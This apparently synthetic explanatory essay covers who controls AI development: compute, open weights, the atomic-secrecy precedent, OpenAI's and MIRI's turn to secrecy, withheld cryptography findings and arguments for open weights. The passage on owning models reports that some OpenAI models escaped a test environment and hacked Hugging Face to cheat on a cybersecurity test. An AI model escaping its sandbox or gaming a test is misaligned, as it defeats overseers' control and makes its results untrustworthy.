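# Who controls AI development: secrecy, open release and concentrated computing power

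## What can be controlled in AI development

Control over AI development is the power to decide who may build the most capable AI systems and who may study, alter or use them. Since the mid-2010s, some laboratories have kept their methods within a small group of experts, while others have published their work, in some cases including the finished model. Some developers have compromised by releasing a model in stages or giving only chosen users access. The United States government has also restricted sales of the specialised chips that large models need.

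How well any of these approaches can work depends partly on what can be controlled. Developing a frontier model, one at or near the highest general capability of its day, requires several inputs and yields several products. Some are easy to keep from other people, but others are nearly impossible to contain once an outsider has a single copy.

### Inputs and outputs

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) lists data, algorithms and compute as the technical inputs to AI, and adds the skilled people who combine them. Algorithms are the ideas and code that define a model's structure and how it is trained. Data is what the model learns from, much of it text from the internet. Compute is the computing power that runs the algorithms on the data. Engineers measure training compute in FLOP. One FLOP is a single arithmetic operation.

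A language model starts with random weights, the numbers that determine how it turns an input into an output. The training program feeds it text, has it predict the next fragment, measures the error and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce that error. After trillions of fragments, the weights hold what the model has learned. Developers then train it further on worked examples and people's ratings of its answers to make it more useful.

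Sastry and colleagues report that the compute used to train notable models doubled about every six months between 2010 and 2023, increasing by a factor of about 350 million. Chips' performance per dollar doubled only roughly every two years, so most of the growth came from developers buying and connecting more chips.

A short calculation gives a feel for the quantities. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, turn FLOP into money by way of the hours that a training run occupies on a chip:

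chip-hours = FLOP ÷ (peak FLOP per second of one chip × share of the peak achieved × 3,600)

The reference chip in this estimate has a peak of just under 10^15 FLOP per second. The estimate is based on the assumptions that the main phase of training achieves 15 to 35 percent of that peak and that a chip rents for $1.50 to $3 an hour. At 25 percent of the peak, a training run of 10^26 FLOP, a size that no publicly known model had reached in February 2024, would need about 112 million chip-hours, or 100,000 chips working for 47 days. At $2 an hour, renting the chips would cost roughly $225 million.

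However, the final training run is a small part of the total expense. Denain and Wu estimate that OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, spent about $5 billion on research compute in 2024, and only a tenth of that on the final training of the models it released. The share was about 12 percent at Z.ai and 23 percent at MiniMax, two smaller Chinese developers. The rest went to experiments, generating artificial training data, and models that were never released. A competitor that already knows which ideas work could skip much of this, so knowledge can partly replace compute. It is hard to tell from three companies how much it does so in practice.

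These developers spend more on compute than on people, even though they pay some of the highest salaries in the technology industry. Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, spent roughly $9.7 billion in 2025, including about $6.8 billion on compute, according to Epoch AI, a research group that collects data on the industry. The rest went to staff and all other expenses. *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026), citing the company's share prospectus, reports that Anthropic spent $5.6 billion on compute in the second quarter of 2026 alone.

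The main product of all this is the weights, which are a very large file. With the weights and enough chips, the developer can run a service in which customers send requests over the internet and the developer's computers work out the answers. This second use of compute is called inference. The developer may also publish papers on how it built the model and how well the model performed in tests.

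A company can give away a model's weights even if it lacks the chips to run the model for every paying customer. *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* (Krywko, 2026) describes how the Beijing company Moonshot AI stopped taking new subscriptions in July 2026, three days after it unveiled its model Kimi K3, because demand had overwhelmed its computing capacity. Moonshot still planned to give the weights away within days.

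### Copies and chips

Economists call a good rival if one person's use leaves less for others, and excludable if its holder can keep others from using it. A chip is both, because the capacity one program uses is unavailable to others, and whoever possesses the chip can shut a user out, if necessary by unplugging it.

Many people can use the same idea at once, and after somebody publishes it, it is hard to stop others from using it. Readers can easily share a paper or a piece of code, even after the original website has deleted it. Patents, contracts and criminal law slow this down, but Sastry and colleagues judge them far from perfect, especially across borders. Their example is RSA, an encryption method that the US government tried and failed to restrict access to in the 1970s.

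If an intruder breaks into a data centre and runs programs on its chips, the owner can cut off access on noticing the intrusion, but cannot take back a file of model weights that the intruder has copied.

Model weights can also be small enough to store easily. A copy of Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* under another user's account on Hugging Face, a website where developers share models, consists of 96 files of about 17 gigabytes each. The total, about 1.6 terabytes, fits on an ordinary external hard drive. For this reason, CSET, a research centre on security and technology at Georgetown University, treats the release of weights as irreversible and says the developer cannot close the model again or contain it.

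A model's weights are useful only to someone with chips to run them. Sastry and colleagues thought that a few dozen chips might be enough to run one copy of a large model, while training one typically took tens of thousands. Serving millions of customers also takes a great many chips, but a group without a large stock may still be able to use a frontier model that it could not have trained.

The other inputs and outputs fall in between:

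- A data set can stay private for years, but anyone who obtains it can copy it as easily as code.
- A skilled researcher can work in only one place at a time, much like a chip, but carries ideas from one employer to the next. Civil liberties also limit what a government may do to stop researchers from moving or talking.
- A service leaves the developer in charge. It can refuse a customer, watch for misuse or withdraw the model. The answers, however, belong to the copyable world, and a competitor can train its own model on them, a practice known as distillation. Denain and Wu cite a disclosure by Anthropic that MiniMax had extracted more than 13 million exchanges with Claude in this way.
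- A paper is easy to copy but may not be enough to work from. Krakovna (2016), in *Clopen AI*, pointed out that researchers often struggle to reproduce a result from the paper alone, because so much depends on settings that its authors found by trial and error.

Weights are in one respect the reverse of a paper. They hand over the finished ability and leave out most of the recipe.

### Kinds of openness

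Since there are so many things to share or withhold, "open" and "closed" are crude words for a developer's policy. Bostrom (2016), in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development*, separated the kinds of openness that people tend to run together. A developer can be open about:

- source code, the programs that define and train its systems;
- science, meaning its algorithms, findings and ideas;
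- data, the material it trains on;
- safety techniques, its methods for assessing risks and keeping a system under control;
- capabilities, what its systems can do now and what it expects of the next ones;
- goals, including its plans, its values and the way it governs itself.

Each of these is a matter of degree. Bostrom observed that even the most open laboratory of 2016 could have been more open, for instance by letting outsiders listen in on its research conversations and management meetings. When Bostrom uses "openness" without qualification, he means the prompt release of all relevant source code and the free publication of algorithms and ideas. Krakovna distinguished openness about technical information, such as papers, data and code, from openness about strategic information, such as goals, forecasts and the membership of ethics boards.

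The debate now centres on model weights, which neither Bostrom nor Krakovna listed. Training has since become so expensive that a finished model is valuable even without the method used to train it. The usual classification of models therefore starts with the weights.

A closed model's weights stay with the developer, and outsiders can use the model only through the developer's service, if at all. Anthropic's Claude models are closed, and access to them can be narrow. According to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic files for IPO*, the company did not widely release one of them, Mythos, and used it with partners to find and close security vulnerabilities.

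Anyone can download, run and alter the weights of an open-weight model. The largest current example is Kimi K3.1 Pro, the successor to K3, whose weights Moonshot put on Hugging Face in November 2026. TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) gives its size as 2.8 trillion parameters (roughly, the number of weights), of which about 104 billion are active at any one step. For the earlier K3, Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3 License* (2026) covers the code for training and running the model as well as its weights. *Moonshot AI Says Kimi K3 Is World's First Open-Source 3T-Class Model* (Lv, 2026) reports that the company also published a technical report and several of its training tools alongside K3. The licence does not list training data among the things it grants.

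A fully open-source model also includes the training data, the complete code and a licence that lets anyone use them for any purpose. The best-known examples are the Olmo models from the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit laboratory in Seattle, which released the third generation in November 2025. An outsider with enough computing power can in principle use these parts to repeat the training from the beginning.

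In practice, people use these terms more loosely than the definitions above. CSET would reserve "open-source" for models whose licences meet the ten criteria that programmers apply to open-source software. It doesn't count Llama 2, an open-weight model from Meta, because the model's licence doesn't meet those criteria. Journalists and companies seldom follow this rule. People's Daily's *China's homegrown large models power the global open-source ecosystem* (2026) calls Kimi K3.1 Pro open-source, then explains that for AI models the term mainly refers to open weights. Most news about "open-source AI" is also about open-weight models.

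All three classes describe only technical information, not how much a developer discloses about its safety techniques, capabilities and goals. The developer of a closed model may publish far more about its safety tests than the developer of an open-weight model.

### Timeline

- 2015 to 2016: Researchers at Google, Facebook, Microsoft and Baidu regularly presented their latest work at conferences and posted it online, sometimes with the source code, as Bostrom recorded at the time. OpenAI started in December 2015 with openness as part of its name.
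- February to November 2019: OpenAI released GPT-2, a model that writes text, in steps, beginning with a small version.
- 7 October 2022: The United States prohibited sales to Chinese organisations of the chips most relevant to AI, and restricted sales of the equipment for making them. It updated the rules a year later.
- March 2023: OpenAI brought out GPT-4 without disclosing its size, its training data or its training method. Sastry and colleagues set the published accounts of GPT-2 and GPT-4 side by side to illustrate how much more reserved leading developers were becoming about their algorithms.
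- January 2025: The Chinese company DeepSeek published the weights of R1, a model that came close to the best American systems of the day. The Chinese-language article People's Daily's *国产大模型引领全球开源生态 累计下载量突破100亿次* (2026) credits DeepSeek's models of that period with sharply reducing the compute needed to run a model. By July 2026 Chinese models accounted for 41 percent of the past year's downloads from Hugging Face, according to Guangming Online's *China reshapes global AI landscape with trillion-parameter open-weight models* (2026).
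- First half of 2026: The US government pressed Anthropic to remove restrictions from its models. Anthropic refused, and the Pentagon declared the company a supply chain risk, Tom's Hardware reports.
- July 2026: Moonshot released the weights of Kimi K3. Shortly beforehand Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, had publicly attacked the prospect of a world in which open-weight models dominate.
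- November 2026: Moonshot released the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro. In the same week TechNode carried a report that the American company Oracle had cancelled a $7 billion lease of AI chips to Tencent, a Chinese one, under pressure from the US government.

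## The case for secrecy in small expert groups

People who favour secrecy start from the fact that nobody can withdraw a published method, or a file of weights that strangers have downloaded. Withholding a harmless result for a year delays its use by a year, but discoverers who publish a dangerous one cannot undo the damage.

Knowledge can be dangerous even when nearly everyone who has it is careful. Bostrom gives the example of a microorganism that is cheap to engineer and extremely expensive to defend against. Once many independent people can make it, somebody will eventually release it, perhaps by accident, perhaps in a war or as blackmail. A little arithmetic shows how much the number of holders matters. If each holder independently has a 1 percent chance of causing a release within ten years, the chance that n holders cause at least one is

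1 − 0.99^n

which comes to about 10 percent for ten holders and 99 percent for five hundred.

A small group can keep that number low while it works on a defence, and it can still publish when the defence is ready. If the group is also ahead of everyone else in building the technology, it can slow down without immediately losing its lead. Bostrom worked out this last point in detail for AI.

### How a lead allows a pause

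Bostrom did not defend secrecy across the board. He expected more openness to do good in the short term, and he wanted developers to share their safety techniques and their goals. His worry was the final stretch before somebody builds a superintelligent system, one that far outperforms people. The argument goes like this:

1. Openness gives every developer the same algorithms and often the same code. Only compute and data then set them apart, so more developers will be close to the front.
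2. Some of the work on control, the task of making a system do what its designers intend, may have to come last. A safety method may depend on details of the finished system, so that nobody can invent or install it earlier.
3. Suppose that designing, installing and testing such a method takes six months after everything else works.
4. A developer that is a year ahead, say, can spend the six months and still be first. One whose closest rival is two months behind gives up the lead by waiting, and perhaps any influence over what happens next.
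5. If many rivals are near the front, at least one of them will probably go ahead without the safety method. A large number of rivals will also find it harder to agree that they should all wait.

The same reasoning applies to safety methods that reduce performance. If a safe system runs a hundred times slower than an unsafe one, a developer in a close race loses by choosing it. A developer with a long lead can accept the slower system for a while and use the time to find a better method or to get worldwide agreement against launching unsafe systems.

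Bostrom acknowledged that closed development makes it more likely that one small group captures the benefits of advanced AI. He thought the harm openness does to safety matters more if the aim is to avoid human extinction or a comparable disaster. He found it more plausible that a close race is preferable if one cares mainly about people alive today, because it improves their chances of sharing in the benefits.

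However, a lead improves safety only if the leader is ahead by more than the delay that safety work causes, and wants to use the time for that work. Secrecy protects the leader's advantage equally well if the leader is careless.

### The physicists who stopped publishing

The usual precedent comes from atomic physics, where scientists censored themselves before any government told them to. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025), a study of how American law could restrict AI research, quotes Enrico Fermi, who built the first nuclear reactor. In a remark that *Physics Today* printed in 1955, after his death, Fermi said that physicists, not generals or security officers, had started the secrecy, and that Leo Szilard was mostly responsible.

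German chemists split the uranium atom in December 1938. Szilard, a Hungarian refugee in New York, realised that if each split released more than one neutron, those neutrons could split further atoms in a chain reaction, and a bomb might be possible. In February 1939 he wrote to Frédéric Joliot in Paris, whose group was working on the same question, and suggested not publishing such results. The plan needed every laboratory to join, so it failed when Joliot refused. His group published its count of the neutrons in *Nature* that April, and the New York physicists let their own papers appear too.

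By 1940, with Europe at war, the idea had more support. Szilard held back a paper in February, and later that year American journals agreed to send papers on fission to a committee of scientists before printing them. Mark and Scher, drawing on a history of classification by Arvin Quist, write that the most important withheld result was probably the American measurements showing that graphite, a form of carbon, would work very well as a moderator. A reactor needs a moderator to slow neutrons down so that they split more uranium.

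German scientists made the same measurement, got it wrong and turned to heavy water, but never had enough of it for the key experiments. A published American figure could have shown them their mistake. Quist concluded only that the German effort might have gone quite differently if they had seen it, and the evidence doesn't seem to support a stronger claim. Germany also put far fewer resources into its project than the United States did, so the withheld paper cannot be the only reason the German project fell short.

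Withholding fission research also hinted at its military importance. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American and British scientists had stopped publishing on fission, guessed that they were working on a bomb, and wrote to Stalin to urge him to start a Soviet project.

The scientists soon lost control of the secrecy they had begun. Building a bomb took factories that only a government could pay for, and the government imposed its own rules. After the war, the Atomic Energy Act made information about nuclear weapons secret from the moment anyone thought of it. Mark and Scher suggest that this regime may have helped limit the bomb's spread, since nine states have nuclear weapons and there is no widely publicised report of anyone else having one. But enriching uranium is slow, costly and hard to hide, which would have kept most groups from building a bomb even if they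 had known exactly how.

The comparison with AI also begins to fail here. A physicist with all the secret papers still had to build a bomb, while someone with a copy of a frontier model's weights has the finished product and needs only enough chips to run it. The precedent is therefore more relevant to research ideas than to weights. Secrecy matters more for weights, and a single leak would do more harm.

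The people involved also differ. Szilard had to persuade a small number of colleagues, most of whom feared the same enemy. AI companies employ thousands of people, who often change jobs, and the companies sell the results of their work.

The physicists also kept their secrets to win a race. When Germany surrendered in May 1945, the American project carried on and tested its first bomb two months later. The physicists showed that scientists can agree to withhold results, but nobody used a lead to pause, and Bostrom's argument depends on that happening.

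### OpenAI's turn from openness

In May 2015, before OpenAI opened, Sam Altman wrote to Elon Musk that humanity almost certainly could not be stopped from developing AI. He proposed a "Manhattan Project for AI" whose technology would belong to the world through a non-profit. The exchange appears in *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*. That November, with OpenAI still not open, Altman planned an exception to openness in the bylaws, which would require the board's consent before anyone released technology that could endanger humanity.

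In public, the founders stressed openness. In his December 2015 draft of the launch announcement, Musk wrote that the aim was to spread AI technology as broadly as possible so that its power would not become too concentrated. He told a journalist at the time that the best defence against misuse was to give AI to as many people as possible.

Within weeks, Musk received a message, dated 2 January 2016, objecting that open-sourcing AI would not magically solve the safety problem and might even increase the risk to the world. The sender's name is blacked out in the archive, but Internal Tech Emails' *Steve Jobs and hiring* (2026) identifies him as Demis Hassabis, co-founder of Google's AI laboratory DeepMind. Hassabis referred Musk to *Should AI Be Open?*, a post on the blog Slate Star Codex, for the details.

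Musk forwarded the email to his colleagues, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, summarised the post. The post described a "hard takeoff", in which an AI system goes from modest to overwhelming ability so fast that nobody can correct a mistake. If that can happen, and if a safe system is harder to build than an unsafe one, then publishing everything helps an unscrupulous person with a lot of hardware build the unsafe one. Sutskever concluded that OpenAI should become less open as it got closer to building AI. He wrote that "open" meant that everyone should benefit from the results and that it was "totally OK to not share the science", and Musk agreed in a reply five minutes later.

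Sutskever added in brackets that sharing everything was still the right strategy for the time being, "for recruitment purposes". OpenAI (2024) made the email public when Musk sued, but the quotation in the body of its post stops before those brackets. The omitted remark suggests that OpenAI's early openness was partly a way to hire people. Bostrom had noticed that employers across the field had the same incentive to be open, because researchers like to work where they can publish and build a reputation.

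Greg Brockman, another founder, made a similar argument to a fact-checker from *Wired* in March 2016. He wrote that giving away research was best in the short term, but that it might later be better not to share a dangerous technology immediately, and that OpenAI would give away the benefits in any case.

Bostrom's paper of the same year discusses such a policy of starting open and closing later. He reasoned that early openness has little downside because the ideas will have spread anyway by the time it matters. But a developer that keeps the right to close cannot use openness as a promise to share, and the hope of sharing was a main reason for being open. Outsiders who took the name OpenAI as a commitment had no way of knowing about the exception.

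OpenAI had completed its turn to secrecy by March 2023, when it withheld the details of how it had built GPT-4. The "GPT-4 Technical Report" cited the competitive landscape and safety as reasons. Sutskever told *The Verge* that week that safety was not yet as salient a reason as competition, but he expected that to change.

By then OpenAI also had investors to consider. OpenAI says its founders realised in early 2017 that they would need billions of dollars a year, mostly for compute. The non-profit raised less than $45 million from Musk and just over $90 million from other donors. According to OpenAI, Musk agreed that a for-profit company was needed but wanted majority ownership and control of it. He left in 2018.

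In his first complaint against OpenAI, Musk called it "a closed-source de facto subsidiary" of Microsoft, as Fortune's *OpenAI emails show Elon Musk backed plans to become for profit business* (2024) reported. The dispute reached a jury in Oakland, California, in spring 2026. Musk, who had put in $38 million, accused Altman and Brockman of turning OpenAI into a money-making business without his knowledge, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). On 18 May the nine jurors rejected his claims after deliberating for about two hours. Their verdict was advisory, and Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted it the same day.

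Musk lost only because he had missed the three-year deadline for suing, and the jury did not rule on whether OpenAI had betrayed its original purpose, Fortune's *Jury rules against Elon Musk in suit against OpenAI* (2026) explains. Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring* adds that both claims, breach of charitable trust and unjust enrichment, failed because of the deadline, and that the jurors did not decide whether Microsoft had helped. Neither side can therefore cite the verdict as a judgment on OpenAI's turn to secrecy. Musk's lawyer reserved the right to appeal.

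### MIRI's closed research

OpenAI closed up while it was building products. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a small non-profit in Berkeley, had nothing to sell. It works on alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals that people intend. In 2018 it made its research "nondisclosed-by-default", so that most results would stay inside unless the staff decided to release them, usually because they expected a specific gain for safety. Nate Soares (2018), in MIRI's *2018 Update*, gave five reasons:

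- MIRI was in a hurry, because it thought that advanced AI could destroy humanity and did not know how much time was left.
- Half-finished ideas would be of little use to outsiders. Soares compared them to the laboratory notebooks of Michael Faraday, hundreds of pages that other physicists could ignore until James Clerk Maxwell turned them into a few equations.
- Researchers would get further if they did not have to explain and justify their intuitions to a wide audience.
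- An insight into alignment might also help people build more powerful AI, and researchers thought more freely when they did not have to worry about this.
- Even when the worry turned out to be silly, it was better to deal with it before publishing an idea than before mentioning it to a colleague.

The argument depends mostly on the fourth reason, which Soares illustrated with two examples from mathematics. Interval arithmetic calculates with upper and lower bounds, so the user knows how large the error can be. It makes calculations more trustworthy but no faster, so nobody could misuse it to speed up AI. Probability theory cannot by itself recognise a cat in a photograph, but people relied on it to build programs that can. MIRI could not tell in advance whether its own results would be more like interval arithmetic or probability theory.

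His evidence that secrecy helps people think came from MIRI's own staff, who reported that their discussions ranged more widely at closed retreats, where everyone knew that nothing they said would be shared outside the group. This is believable, but the staff already favoured the policy, and MIRI had no comparison group.

Soares acknowledged that the policy had drawbacks. MIRI would find it harder to collaborate with researchers elsewhere who were working on the same problems, which he called "a real cost and not worth dismissing". It would also get less criticism from visitors and distant colleagues, find it harder to judge potential recruits, and have less to show donors. The longer it waited to release a result, the more likely somebody else would waste time rediscovering it. He still expected the policy to speed up the research considerably.

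In December 2020 MIRI told its supporters that the research had made limited progress and that its leaders were looking for more promising approaches. In January 2024 it announced that it would focus on policy and public communication because it no longer believed alignment research was likely to succeed in time.

The failure of MIRI's research is only weak evidence against secrecy. Soares had described the work as "blue sky" research, and it might have failed just as badly in public. But MIRI published so little of it that outsiders cannot judge whether early criticism would have saved a few years.

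### The withheld attacks on cryptography

A case from December 2026 is much closer to the physicists' graphite paper. Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced on 5 December that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies had reported the weaknesses to the US government and restricted access to the findings. They did not name the affected algorithms and are withholding their methods and the exact dates of discovery.

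There are good reasons for secrecy here. The weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics, so the affected algorithms have to be replaced wherever they are used, which takes much longer than fixing a programming error. Until that is done, the method would be very useful to an attacker. Defenders can do without it because they only need to know which algorithms to switch to. The United States already has standards for post-quantum cryptography, which uses different mathematics and is meant to withstand future quantum computers. The two companies say that the weaknesses do not affect these standards, and they plan to finish moving their own systems in the first half of 2027. Unusually, the people asking for secrecy can estimate when it should no longer be needed.

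They also publish some of their work. In July 2026 Anthropic published improved attacks on HAWK, a proposed method for digital signatures, and on a reduced version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its type. The attacks affected no system in use, according to Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026).

VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and to a lesser extent Google had been talking since the summer to the National Security Agency (NSA), the American code-making and code-breaking agency. The companies had not broken encryption, but they thought they plausibly could with enough compute. Officials wanted secrecy, but they also asked the companies to pause the work, partly because they feared that China would steal it. It is unclear whether all of the companies paused.

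The companies defend the research itself, arguing that finding a weakness early gives defenders time and that American laboratories are not the only ones looking. The second point also weakens the case for secrecy. If two companies can each find such weaknesses within months, others may soon do the same, and secrecy would protect users only until then. That may still be long enough if the replacement goes quickly.

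Withholding the details had an immediate downside. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no 'immediate threat'*, reports that people online responded with increasingly alarming guesses, including that banks and large parts of the internet were days or weeks from being vulnerable. Bitcoin fell sharply. Even security experts struggled to tell how serious the threat was, according to Caputo, Pantazi and Kay (2026), in *The world is not ending*, and the joint statement was partly an attempt to reduce the alarm.

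As in the 1940s, researchers began the secrecy and the state is now getting involved. *Un cri de cœur chiffré* (Grubbs, 2026), an essay by an academic cryptographer, cites reports that the NSA is considering security clearances for sensitive AI-assisted research and privileged access to discoveries for itself. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, has suggested reserving the ability to break encryption for government bodies and national laboratories. Grubbs fears that such rules would end independent research in cryptography, and that large companies would negotiate exceptions that small companies and universities would not get. Anthropic has already stopped its customers from using Claude to look for new attacks on widely used cryptography. It expects this to affect fewer than 0.006 percent of sessions on its Opus models, but concedes that it may block some legitimate work, including the design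 of new cryptography. The NSA says that it is protecting the companies from foreign spies and denies that it wants to slow progress.

If Congress went further and classified AI research outright, Mark and Scher expect that courts would treat the law as a prior restraint under the US Constitution, meaning a ban on speech before it occurs. The government would have to show a direct, immediate and irreparable threat to public safety. They note that in the 1990s a federal court sided with Daniel Bernstein, who wanted to publish an encryption algorithm without the licence that the State Department demanded, but the case set no binding precedent. If a company quietly agrees to a request from the NSA instead, no court rules on the question.

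### Groupthink, duplicated effort and profit

Bostrom sees the attractions of secrecy, but he raised one of the best objections to it: a closed group can fool itself about safety more easily than about capability. Failure at a task is visible, while an unsafe system may look fine for a long time. Outsiders are therefore likely to improve safety work more than other work. Cryptographers already act on this principle, and Anthropic and OpenAI invoke it when they write that systems earn trust by surviving repeated attempts to break them.

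Defenders of secrecy can answer that a group may bring in chosen outsiders without making its work public. Bostrom recommended letting external researchers work on safety where this does not reveal too much, and MIRI wanted to keep the option of sharing a result with other closed groups. Outsiders can help catch honest mistakes, but they help less when the insiders pick critics who think as they do. They may also be unable to check a secret project properly.

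Duplicated effort is easier to put into numbers. Bostrom offers a deliberately simple model in which building an AI system takes k separate ideas, and each idea occurs to a researcher at a rate of r per year. If nobody shares anything, a group of n researchers has all k ideas after y years with probability

(1 − e^(−r·n·y))^k

If an idea takes an average of a hundred researcher-years to find, a group of ten is 6.6 times as likely as a lone researcher to find it within ten years. If three such ideas are needed, the group is about 290 times as likely to find them all. Small groups therefore drop out when secrecy forces each group to discover everything itself. Secrecy wastes work and favours whoever is already large, which is a problem for anyone who hopes it will keep power in careful hands. Its defenders reply that the duplicated work creates the lead, because rivals who must repeat it are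 further behind and the leader has longer to pause.

The objection about profit is harder to answer, because outsiders cannot tell a developer that hides a dangerous method from one that hides a lucrative method. OpenAI gave both reasons for its silence about GPT-4, and Sutskever's comment suggests that money mattered more at the time. The danger can be real even when the developer has a commercial motive, but that motive gives outsiders a reason to ask for more than the developer's word.

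To judge whether a developer's secrecy is meant to prevent misuse or protect profits, outsiders can look at what it shares. A developer that worries mainly about misuse has little reason to hide its safety techniques, its goals or how it governs itself, and Bostrom favoured openness about all of these. When OpenAI released GPT-4, it also published an account of the model's dangerous behaviour in tests, so by this standard its secrecy was not purely commercial.

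The developer's opinion of itself is worth much less. Bostrom warned that most groups will consider themselves exceptionally altruistic and safety-minded, whether or not they are, and can use this belief to justify keeping others out. In February 2016, a few weeks after agreeing that OpenAI need not share its science, Musk told Brockman that it would be "really bad news" if DeepMind won. Hassabis, who ran DeepMind, had just warned Musk that OpenAI's approach was the dangerous one.

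## The case for open publication and open weights

In 1942 the American sociologist Robert Merton described the unwritten rules he thought scientists lived by, one of which was that a finding belongs to the whole community. Colleagues owe the discoverer recognition, such as naming a law after her, but she has no say in who uses the finding. Merton called this norm "communism", meaning common ownership, and saw secrecy as its opposite. He justified the norm on the grounds that every discovery builds on earlier ones that other people shared.

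People who want companies to publish their AI research and model weights are applying the scientific norm of open publication to a technology that is mostly privately controlled. How well that norm suits AI depends on why scientists follow it.

### Why scientists share their results

Merton's own explanation, in a 1957 lecture, was the priority rule, under which the first person to publish a discovery gets nearly all the credit. Scientists who want credit therefore have to publish. But the rule also gives them a reason to hide unfinished work, because a rival could use a partial result to finish first.

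Philosophers of science have used mathematical models to work out which effect is stronger. Michael Strevens (2017), in *Scientific Sharing*, argued that scientists could all do better if everyone shared, so they would have reason to agree on a binding norm of sharing. Remco Heesen (2017), in *Communism and the Incentive to Share in Science*, argued that scientists often benefit from sharing even if nobody enforces it, provided that partial results also earn credit.

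A simplified model shows how this works. Suppose n equally fast laboratories are working on a problem with two steps, worth c1 and c2 in credit. One laboratory has just found the first step, and it expects the others to publish that step if they find it. If it publishes now, it collects c1 and has a 1 in n chance of winning the race for c2. If it keeps quiet, it has a 1 in n chance of finishing the second step before any rival finds the first, in which case it collects everything. Otherwise a rival takes c1, and the race for c2 is even again. The expected credit is:

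publish: c1 + c2/n

keep quiet: (1/n) × (c1 + c2) + (1 − 1/n) × (c2/n)

A selfish laboratory does better by publishing the first step whenever c1 is greater than c2/n, where c1 is the credit for the first step, c2 is the credit for the second, and n is the number of laboratories. With ten laboratories, the first step only has to earn more than a tenth as much credit as the second, but with two it has to earn more than half as much. If the first step earns no credit, a selfish laboratory will always hide it.

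In the mid-2010s, many laboratories were close to the front of AI research, and papers were the main reward. Companies also had to let researchers publish to hire them, as OpenAI's founders knew. Today only a few companies are at the front, and the second step is a product that can earn billions of dollars. In the model, both changes make secrecy more attractive. Merton anticipated this conflict when he wrote that the scientific norm of sharing results was incompatible with treating technology as private property.

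Companies that are behind have less to lose by releasing their weights. *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* (Uren, 2026) quotes Zixuan Li, a product director at the Chinese developer Z.ai, as saying it was "necessary to be open right now" if people were to use the company's models. A company with few foreign customers gives up little revenue by releasing its weights, and it gains users and a reputation. However, "right now" suggests that Z.ai could stop releasing its weights once it has both.

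These models explain why people share, but not whether they should. A laboratory that publishes for credit or to win customers has the same incentive when the result is dangerous.

### Four arguments for open weights

Supporters of open weights usually make several arguments at once, although each needs its own evidence.

The argument closest to Merton's is that if many people can scrutinize a model, they will find faults its developer missed. Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter from July, compares open models with open-source software, which supports most of the internet. It adds that closed models can fail in ways outsiders cannot detect.

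Open weights are only partly comparable to open-source software, because nobody can read trillions of weights the way a programmer reads source code to see what it does. Researchers can still do a lot with the weights that they cannot do through a company's service. They can measure what happens inside the model while it answers, retrain it and compare the results, or repeat an old experiment on exactly the same model. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a former technology adviser in the Biden White House, said that losing access to Chinese models would be a "big problem for doing research", according to Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026).

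Faults are also harder to fix in open-weight models than in open-source software. When someone finds a security flaw in open-source software, its maintainers publish a fix and most users install it. The developer of an open-weight model can publish a safer version too, but a person who wants to misuse the model will keep the old one. The letter's signers draw the analogy with software but offer little direct evidence that openness has made AI models safer.

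Better evidence supports the argument that people should be able to own a model instead of renting it. In July 2026 some OpenAI models broke out of a test environment and hacked the model-sharing website Hugging Face to cheat on a cybersecurity test. Hugging Face tried to analyse the attack with closed frontier models, but the models' safeguards interfered because the analysis required sending them real attack commands. It then ran Z.ai's open-weight GLM 5.2 on its own hardware to examine more than 17,000 recorded events. Hugging Face said this took hours instead of days, and Uren notes that none of its sensitive data had to leave the company.

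Customers who rent access to a model can also lose it. American export controls forced Anthropic to take its Fable and Mythos models offline for nearly three weeks in summer 2026, as Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026) recounts. A customer with a downloaded model could have kept working. But the most capable open models can need millions of dollars' worth of hardware to run at full capacity, so many users who downloaded the weights would still rent the chips to run them.

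David Sacks, an outside adviser on AI to the White House, argues for open weights on the grounds of competition. He calls the leading closed laboratories "a duopoly in terms of AI model revenue" and accuses them of wanting the government to remove their open-source competitors. The simplest evidence for his argument is price. Kimi K3 cost roughly 40 percent less than its American rivals when it came out, according to Axios' *Kimi K3's performance bolsters Sacks' case against AI regulation* (2026). Any company with enough chips can also offer an open model to customers, which limits what the developer can charge. But free weights push prices down only as long as somebody keeps spending heavily to train new models and then gives them away. Competition between models may also do little to spread power if a few companies own the chips.

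The fourth argument is about people under authoritarian rule. Gladstein (2026) argues in *Why Open-Weight AI Models Are Critical for Freedom* that dissidents cannot safely use ChatGPT or Claude, because the companies can read their questions, governments can demand the records and spies can steal them. Closed services also generally require a credit card from a trusted bank, which excludes billions of people. A model on the user's own computer avoids these problems, and no company or government can switch it off remotely.

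Gladstein trains activists through the Human Rights Foundation, an American non-profit that has given AI assistants to dozens of prominent campaigners in the past year. He describes apps for the families of jailed dissidents, tools for organising protests more securely, and ways of communicating when the internet goes down. Gladstein runs the programme himself, and his examples are better evidence that AI is useful to activists than that a local model is good enough. He concedes that models small enough for a phone cannot yet run the personal agents that activists need.

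Many of the best open models come from China. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, points out that Chinese developers build some political restrictions into the weights before release. A dissident may therefore have privacy when she uses a Chinese model but not get a straight answer about Chinese politics. She can still retrain an open model or choose another one, and a closed service gives her much less room to do so.

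### The dispute over Kimi K3

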